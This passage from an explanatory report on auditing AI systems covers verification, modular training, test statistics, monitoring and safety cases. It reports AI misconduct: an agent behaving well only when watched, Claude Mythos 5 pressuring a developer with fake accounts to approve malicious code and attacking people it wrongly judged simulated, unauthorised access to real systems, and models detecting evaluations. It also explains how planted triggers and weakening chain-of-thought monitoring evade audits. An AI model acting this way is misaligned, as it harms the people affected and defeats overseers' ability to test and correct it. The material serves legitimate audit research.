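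Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest a way to join blocks without multiplying Lipschitz constants. For each block, a verifier would prove that inputs within certain ranges always give outputs within certain other ranges. If each block's output ranges fit inside the next block's input ranges, the guarantees connect from the first block to the last. This could give much tighter results, because each block only has to behave well on inputs it might receive. Ladner and Althoff haven't yet made it work for a whole language model. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example, the ranges they can handle are about five times too small.

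### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Researchers who study how networks work often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces some behaviour. If such a claim were reliable, an auditor could examine the circuit and ignore the rest of the network.

The usual way to test a circuit is to replace everything outside it with fixed values and check whether the outputs stay about the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use an ordinary verifier to prove that, for every input in a region, the outputs of the full network and the circuit differ by no more than a set amount. They can also prove that the circuit keeps working across a range of replacement values, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

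Hadad and colleagues' algorithm starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the outputs agree. This may not find the smallest circuit. In one of their examples, removing any one of three components breaks the circuit, but removing two of them together doesn't, because their effects cancel. They therefore define four degrees of minimality, and the stronger ones take more computation to establish.

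Circuits that researchers had found by sampling failed under even tiny changes to the input, whereas the new circuits came with proofs. All of these experiments used image networks of the kind that verifiers already handle. The proof shows only that the circuit behaves like the network, so someone still has to work out whether the circuit is safe.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar for parts of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model uses, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences, allowing very small changes to the input. They could certify that one head kept its main focus in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the other head in only one. An auditor relying on the original finding would have treated the two heads as equally dependable.

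### What this means for claims such as honesty

All of these methods need a specification. Gross and colleagues' method works for any performance measure that has a formal definition, given a description of the inputs the model will receive. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the definition takes one line. Nobody has written a formal definition of honesty, which would have to determine, for any conversation and reply, whether the reply misleads the user. That depends on what is true, what the model has represented internally and what the user will conclude.

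A developer could use a second AI model to rate whether replies are honest, and then prove that it would rate nearly all of the first model's replies as honest. The proof would cover only those ratings, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the second model can rate dishonest replies as honest.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes close to this subject. Ladner and colleagues explain that European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. The set includes a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that recognises when a user is asking this. The verifier had to prove that the classifier would still recognise the question after small changes in wording. A second classifier dealt with medical questions. Across the two, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and found counterexamples to the other 662.

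Even a successful proof here covers only the recognition of a question, so the chatbot could still answer it falsely. A larger model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what happens after that. The proof is also limited to a box around the rewordings that the researchers generated, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside that box.

Other researchers hope to detect dishonesty from a model's internal features. Ladner and Althoff show that such readings can be unreliable. They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. On average, about two to nine of the 20 could change, depending on the model and the tool. In one example, the features for a request indicated pathogen culture at first, but workplace culture after a slight rewording. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked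 the first version and allowed the second.

Part of the problem is that the tools that extract the features only approximate the model. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of these tools with verification in mind and reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. The model itself is also unstable, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word substitutions.

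Stability alone wouldn't be enough. Ladner and Althoff point out that a tool that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless. Verification can show that a tool's description matches the model's calculations within some limit, but a person still has to determine whether a feature labelled "deception" tracks deception.

Proofs are therefore most useful for small networks with a few well-defined inputs. For the company's fraud network, an auditor could ask for a proof that every invoice between three and ten times the usual amount sets off the alarm. In this range *x* is between 2 and 9, so the score is at least 2, and a verifier could confirm this almost instantly.

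## The case for building networks whose parts can be inspected separately

Ordinary training scores a language model only on its outputs. A model that stores all its information about viruses in one part of the network gets the same score as one that spreads it over every layer, provided they predict the next word equally well. An auditor therefore has no reason to expect that information to be in one place. Some researchers want to change how developers build networks so that an auditor can examine or delete one part at a time.

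### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to all the numbers that pass between layers, and a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models whose neurons have only a few connections each. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zero weight has no effect, so an auditor can ignore it.

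The researchers tested these models on 20 small tasks in Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes strings. Python requires a string that opens with a single quotation mark to end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit has nine connections and works as follows:

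1. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
3. That value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause errors. When the researchers gave the complete model long lists, it did start closing nested lists wrongly. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

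An auditor could conclude from the string circuit alone that nine connections are enough to close a string correctly. To conclude that the model will always close strings correctly, the auditor also has to know that nothing else in the network overrides those connections. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use. The bracket circuit leaves more to check, because its six main components have 283 connections and the pieces left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217.

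The circuit may also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and also found mostly smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. That circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he".

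A second experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the search examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The search often found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else, and an auditor who read only the circuit would have learned the wrong rule. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. A proof that the circuit and the network agree, like those Hadad and colleagues produced for image networks, would avoid the problem for the inputs it covers.

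Most of a sparse network also remains unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a language model to write a short rule for when each of a sample of nonzero weights matters, then tested the rules on new text. About 15% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, so an auditor would still have to work out what the weight does.

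Other researchers limit how many neurons can be active at once instead of restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only eight of each layer's 8,192 neurons can be active for any word. They had another AI model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict when that neuron would be active. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of similar quality. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, applied a related idea to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. An auditor of such a model could see which concepts are active, but the layers that combine them still have ordinary, dense weights.

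### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Gradient routing has a more modest aim. The developer sets aside some weights for a skill or subject, trains the network so that it stores that knowledge there, and then deletes those weights, without the auditor having to understand them.

For each training text, a computer calculates the gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. Ordinary training then adjusts each weight by a small multiple, η, of its gradient. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, adds a mask *m* that depends on both the text and the part of the network. In its simplest form, the rule is

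new weight = old weight − η × *m* × *g*

where *m* is 1 if this text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a strict version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia:

| Training text | Weights active during prediction | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
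| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the biology weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues tried an earlier version on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed only 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions about virology. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on web text, followed by two virology documents. Its error remained 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above on web text. The removal had some lasting effect, but retraining on two virology documents is a weak test of what a determined attacker could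 recover.

Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on their 254-million-parameter model. They retrained it on biology until it did as well as a model with nothing removed. This took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with a standard method that tries to erase knowledge after ordinary training took only 50 steps.

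A developer can make different versions of a model from one training run if the model has several sets of removable weights. For example, the developer could keep virology in the version for a vaccine laboratory and remove it from the public one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes such models, with up to 5 billion parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. At every size tested, removing modules had about the same effect as leaving texts on those subjects out of training.

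### Whether a removed skill can reappear

An auditor can confirm in seconds that the virology weights are zero. The important question is whether the remaining weights learned virology too.

The other weights might have learned the removed knowledge from texts that the developer failed to label. Shilov and colleagues measured this by deleting the Spanish weights from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked into the other weights. This is probably because the Spanish weights already predict Spanish well, which leaves the other weights less to learn from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Larger models leaked less, but the largest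 had only 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues tested a larger model with labels on only half the data. After they removed the modules, it predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. A model trained with the labelled texts filtered out did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. When labels are missing, removing modules therefore works much better than filtering, but it still leaves the model with a lot of ability in the restricted subjects.

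Some of the remaining ability comes from other subjects. Even a perfectly filtered model can learn something about viruses from texts on cells and medicine, and no rule about labelled texts can prevent this. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

The training rule also affects what an auditor can conclude. Under Shilov and colleagues' rule, the auditor could check the training program locally, by reading the masking code to confirm that no text labelled as biology directly changed the weights that remain. Those texts can still affect the remaining weights indirectly, because the biology weights are active while unlabelled texts change the others. Roland and colleagues let restricted texts change the shared weights as well, about half the time in their main experiment. Their evidence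 that little of the skill stays in those weights comes from retraining the model and testing it as a whole.

A skill can also return after the audit. The developer might fine-tune the model on new data, or a user might paste a virology textbook into the conversation. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only 512 texts per subject, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the skill. They also haven't tested the effect of training the model to follow instructions, a step nearly every commercial model goes through. So before concluding that a model can't help with virology, an auditor has to check the labels, all later training, and what the model can read while it is in use.

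Gradient routing is harder to apply to honesty, because no collection of texts contains everything a model needs to deceive. In the closest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. The trainers could see whether it had reached the diamond or the ghost in only some of the games, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. After ordinary training, the agent avoided the ghost when it was being watched and headed for nearby ghosts otherwise.

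Cloud and colleagues then routed the observed games to two separate modules, one for each target, and used only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. This is encouraging because the agent couldn't benefit from detecting when it was unobserved. But the method works only if the remaining module can act sensibly on its own. In a language model, honest and deceptive replies draw on the same grammar and facts, so it is hard to see which part a developer could delete.

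### Writing a part from a specification

The most direct way to get a readable part is to write it. Programmers can already compile some programs into network weights. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues had a language model turn a plain English description into a Python program that sets every weight of a small network without training data. They then tried to prove that each of their 15 networks gives the right answer on every input in a stated range, and succeeded for 12.

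One of these networks checks card numbers. The usual rule doubles every second digit, adds the digits of any two-digit result, and requires the total to be a multiple of 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible card numbers, far too many to try. But each of the 16 digits adds between 0 and 9 to the total, so the total can take only 145 values. The proof goes through the digits one at a time and tracks the possible running totals instead of full card numbers, which takes a tenth of a second.

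The weights are also whole numbers or short binary fractions, and the sums stay small enough that standard 32-bit arithmetic never rounds them. The proof therefore applies to the network as it actually runs, which isn't guaranteed for many proofs about trained networks. It would not hold in the 16-bit arithmetic that many AI chips use, where a network for finding shortest paths, for example, goes wrong at the first step.

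The proofs found errors that ordinary testing can miss. When the researchers altered single weights, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong. The proofs also give the exact limits of each network. The shortest-path network passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but it reports any distance above 4,096 as 4,096, without a warning.

In another trial, the language model wrote networks for 30 new specifications. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 25 of its first attempts exactly correct. The other five calculated taxes and were within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. None of the networks in the study is a transformer. The researchers note that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. A written network is more useful as an exact part inside a model whose other parts are learned.

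Suppose the invoice agent's model contained a hand-written part that compares each payment with $1,000. An auditor could be certain that this part compares numbers correctly. But the learned layers before it might pass it 900 when the invoice is for $50,000, and the layers after it might not use its result, or might learn a faulty comparison and use that instead. To rule all this out, the auditor would have to understand the learned layers, so it is easier to leave the comparison to the payment gate.

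### What the structure costs

Developers compete on how well their models perform, so they have a strong reason to avoid any structure that makes a model worse or more expensive. The costs vary enormously:

| Method | Cost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Zero weights (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same performance, in training and in use |
| Few active features (Mack and colleagues) | 8 to 14 times the training cost at 1.3 billion parameters |
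| Removable biology weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 5% to 6% more computation |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | About the same training computation, with slightly more parameters |

Training a model with mostly zero weights to match an ordinary model that cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues accept that such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Better software could reduce the cost, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it is still difficult to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Removable modules are cheaper, but Roland and colleagues warn that they would take significant effort to put into production, and that leading developers may not want the complexity.

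Supporters reply that only the parts a safety claim depends on need to be readable. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few safety-critical properties might be enough for significant guarantees, even if the rest of the network stays opaque. This reply is strong for dangerous knowledge, where using removable weights carries a penalty of a few percent and the developer can label most of the relevant texts.

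Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a powerful ordinary model on the narrow subject of deception alone. They have tried this method on small models, using "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and carried that change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on punctuation at the end of a line.

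An auditor checking for deception would then be reading a stand-in for the real model. The developer would have to show that the two behave the same way on the inputs where the real model might deceive someone, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. Even if the auditor found a readable circuit for deception and the developer removed it, the unreadable layers might contain another.

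## The case for testing the whole system

Nobody has yet built a language model in which an auditor can find all the deception in one place. Many people who work on AI audits would therefore judge a model mainly by what it does, testing the complete system in conditions close to real use, and would also examine the company that built it. They have in mind claims like the one about the invoice agent's honesty, because it concerns the meaning of what the trained model writes.

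Testing has an advantage over proof for such claims because a tester only has to recognise a failure when one happens, whereas a proof needs a specification in advance. If the agent reports that it checked a supplier's bank details and the log shows that it never opened the file, the tester can see the problem without a formal definition of honesty.

The warning from Brundage and colleagues about examining one component in isolation also applies to the whole company. The auditor of the invoice agent might confirm that the payment gate works but never learn that the company is trying out a second agent that has the bank password. An AI developer might guard its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the product's safeguards.

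### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would verify an AI company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

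Auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained an undisclosed model. Auditors also need to know who can approve a release and what pressures people were under when they wrote internal documents, because this affects how far to trust those documents.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, and each depends less on the company's word than the one before:

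| Level | Duration | Typical access | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
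| 3, high | Years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception through compromised monitoring tools or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A typical level 1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, auditors would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that customers are using the model they examined. Only levels 3 and 4 are designed to detect a company that is lying, and level 4 would rely partly on secure hardware that proves what ran. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal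 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

How long a finding stays valid would depend on how fast its subject changes. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. For settings that can change daily, such as filters and the tools an agent may use, software would continuously monitor the system and flag any departure from the certified version. A material change would automatically downgrade a certificate, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for what counts as material.

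### Why queries are not enough

An auditor with query access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than this. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back, or look for signs of deception in its internal numbers.

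Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also test versions of a model without its safeguards, since an attacker who broke the safeguards would be using such a version. Internal records matter because a company might run twenty tests and publish only the twelve that went well, and auditors could not discover the other eight by querying the model.

Auditors' access varied widely in late 2026. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR had far deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

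In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has announced a pilot with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes an approach in which evaluators work inside the developer and test its specific safety claims.

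Evaluators who work this closely with a company may lose their independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. That is good evidence of METR's candour, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and want the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on that company.

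### What a clean record of tests shows

Suppose an auditor tests the invoice agent *n* times and it never misleads its operator. If the agent misleads with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, the auditor sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

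*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the agent writes 2,000 reports a month, 3,000 clean trials are compatible with an average of two misleading reports a month. That may be acceptable for invoices. For a failure that could kill people, an auditor might want evidence that the rate is below one in a million, which takes three million clean trials. At a dollar each, the trials would cost at least five times as much as a whole level 1 audit. Many agent tasks cost more than a dollar, and some take hours.

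The rule also assumes more than it seems to:

- The trials must be independent. If the auditor makes 3,000 tests by changing names and amounts in 60 basic scenarios, the record may be worth little more than 60 trials, which gives a limit of 5%.
- Someone has to notice each failure. If the grader detects only half of the misleading reports, 3,000 trials count as 1,500.
- The system must stay the same. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit only from 0.10% to 0.16%. But if the developer then retrains the model to fix it, the auditor has a new system and has to start counting again. Reusing the old tests would be worse, because the developer may have fixed only the cases in them.

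### Failures that random tests are unlikely to find

A low failure rate can also hide a failure that someone can cause at will. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs needs to be certain that a network computes exactly the right function.

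Their simplest case is a circuit of threshold gates. Each gate adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer on every input. Someone adds one gate that computes

*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 2

Each *x* is 0 or 1, so this gate outputs 1 only when the first three inputs are 1, 0, 1. If it feeds into the final gate with a large enough weight, it overrides the answer for that pattern and changes nothing otherwise.

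Three inputs have eight possible patterns, so there are eight altered circuits of this kind, one for each pattern. Each test contains only one pattern, so it can expose only one altered circuit, and the auditor needs at least eight tests to rule them all out. If the trigger is *t* inputs long, the auditor needs at least 2ᵗ tests.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the same bound holds for a simplified kind of transformer with one extra attention head in its last layer and six extra numbers at each position. Real language models have room for far more. A five-character code takes 40 bits, so ruling out every such trigger would take about a trillion tests. A model that obeys anyone who writes the right code on an invoice would almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests. Its failure rate on random invoices would be below 0.1%, but an attacker who knew the code could make it fail every time.

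Allowing a small number of errors doesn't help much. Certification still takes exponentially many examples if the number of wrong inputs the auditor will accept grows only moderately with input length. Guaranteeing a low error rate takes far fewer examples, but a system that is wrong on 0.1% of all 40-bit inputs is wrong on about a billion of them.

The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a trigger. It is most worrying where somebody might have planted one, but ordinary training can also leave scattered errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some made no mistakes in extensive checks but made errors on a larger set of tests, often on different inputs from one another. The theorem applies only to auditors who rely on examples. An auditor who could read the circuit might spot the extra gate. This is a reason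 to give auditors the weights, though finding one planted component among billions of weights would be hard.

### When the test differs from real use

The 3/*n* rule applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose all 3,000 test invoices were in English, but 2% of real invoices are in Polish and the agent misreports 20% of the Polish ones. The real failure rate is then at least 0.4%, four times the 0.1% limit the tests seemed to establish.

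More sophisticated statistics have the same weakness. Auditors who run thousands of tests usually need an AI model to judge the results. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) shows how to put a guaranteed limit on such a judge's error rate. The limit depends on the judge's errors on a sample and on the number of bits needed to describe the changes training made to the judge. It holds only while the model under test, its system prompt and the mix of requests stay the same. If a change alters the kind of conversations the judge sees, someone has to recalculate the limit.

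Unlike a bridge or a drug, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, it will pass however many tests the auditor runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found signs that this is a practical concern. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

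Suppose the auditor counts only tests in which the model didn't raise the possibility that it was being tested. At AISI's rate, 3,000 clean tests would shrink to 120, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from roughly 0.1% to 2.5%. The new limit may be too high, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it would anyway, or too low, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

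During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The newer models would do well in these tests under either explanation, so running more tests of the same kind can't resolve the disagreement.

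Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims aren't real is dangerous whatever its motives.

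### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader without their access would have been too reassured.

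A conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities is weak evidence about the next model. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came two weeks later and covered a different danger, AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

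### How supporters of testing respond

Supporters know about these limits and have several ways to get more from a test. An auditor could make tests harder to recognise by slipping fifty fake invoices into the company's ordinary mailbox, where the agent would see them among thousands of real ones. Brundage and colleagues would run tests in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence them, and would forbid developers to train on the test material. Auditors could also plant distinctive marker text in the tests to detect later whether a model was trained on them.

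Tests are easiest to disguise as real work when they check for everyday failures. A test of whether an agent would steal $10 million if it had an unguarded chance is harder to disguise, because such chances rarely arise in real work. Tests run in the real world can also cause harm.

Auditors can also look inside the model for a signal that tracks whether it classifies its situation as a test. If they found one, they could suppress it and run the tests again. A change in behaviour would be a strong warning, while no change would be weaker evidence because they might have suppressed the wrong signal. Goyal and colleagues found with their lie detectors that evidence from a model's internals can be useful without being reliable enough to settle a claim.

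The model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal numbers, and developers rely on it heavily, but it may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way, though it calls both measures imperfect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

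Monitoring after release removes the difference between test and use, because the auditor watches real work, and it supplies far more cases. If a company checks a million real reports and finds none that mislead, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, provided the monitor would have noticed every failure. If the monitor detects only 10% of failures, the limit is 30 in a million. Monitoring can't prevent the first failure unless it acts before the harm is done, so it suits harms that a company can detect early and reverse.

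Monitoring also has to cover the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The tests' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing records requested by METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

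### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Every kind of evidence has gaps, so many supporters want developers to combine different kinds in a safety case. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The argument starts with one overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

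For the invoice agent, the overall claim might be that wrong payments will cost the company no more than $5,000 a month on average. The agent makes 2,000 unsigned payments a month. The payment gate limits each one to $1,000, and an auditor can check this limit by reading the gate's code. Three thousand trials without a wrong payment suggest that at most 0.1% of payments will be wrong. Together, these figures give an expected loss of at most $2,000 a month, well within the claim.

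Writing the argument out also shows what happens if one part fails. If an attacker finds an invoice that reliably fools the agent, the 0.1% figure no longer applies, but the $1,000 limit still does. The company could lose up to $2 million a month unless someone notices. The safety case must therefore also claim that monitoring will detect a run of bad payments within a day or so, and the auditor now knows to test that claim.

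Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure on a larger scale. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across most situations, and separately that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

Two layers are better than one, but an auditor can't calculate the chance that both will fail by multiplying the chances for each. As monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, developers often build the AI monitors that oversee their agents from their own internal models. The misalignment that makes the first layer fail could also weaken the second.

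Zhao proposes using software to maintain the safety case. Each piece of evidence would carry a digital fingerprint of the exact model it describes, and the software would block any release that lacked the required evidence. This could help with the problem of audit findings going out of date quickly, but the software can only check that the evidence exists and meets a set threshold. People still have to decide whether a test measures what the claim is about.

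The embedded evaluators that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose would do some of this testing. They would test several claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a developer's models, that the monitors can be trusted, and that they would detect an agent running without permission inside the company. To check the last claim, evaluators could stage such attempts and count how many the monitors miss. But as with other clean tests, a monitor that caught all of 60 staged attempts could still be missing one in twenty.

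## Whether safe parts add up to a safe whole

Local checks are useful only if their results can be combined into a conclusion about the whole system. An auditor might verify the payment gate, the software that reads the mailbox and each of five agents, but the company wants to know whether it could lose money when they all run together. For ordinary software, computer scientists worked out decades ago the conditions under which guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the whole.

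### Guarantees that depend on other parts

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the auditor writes down what each part guarantees and what it assumes about its neighbours, then confirms that the neighbours' guarantees cover those assumptions.

Suppose the company moves the job of checking signatures out of the payment gate and into a second program, the signature checker. The gate asks the checker about every payment above $1,000 and sends the payment only if the answer is "valid". The auditor can split the payment claim in two:

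- Checker: it answers "valid" only if an employee signed that exact payee and amount.
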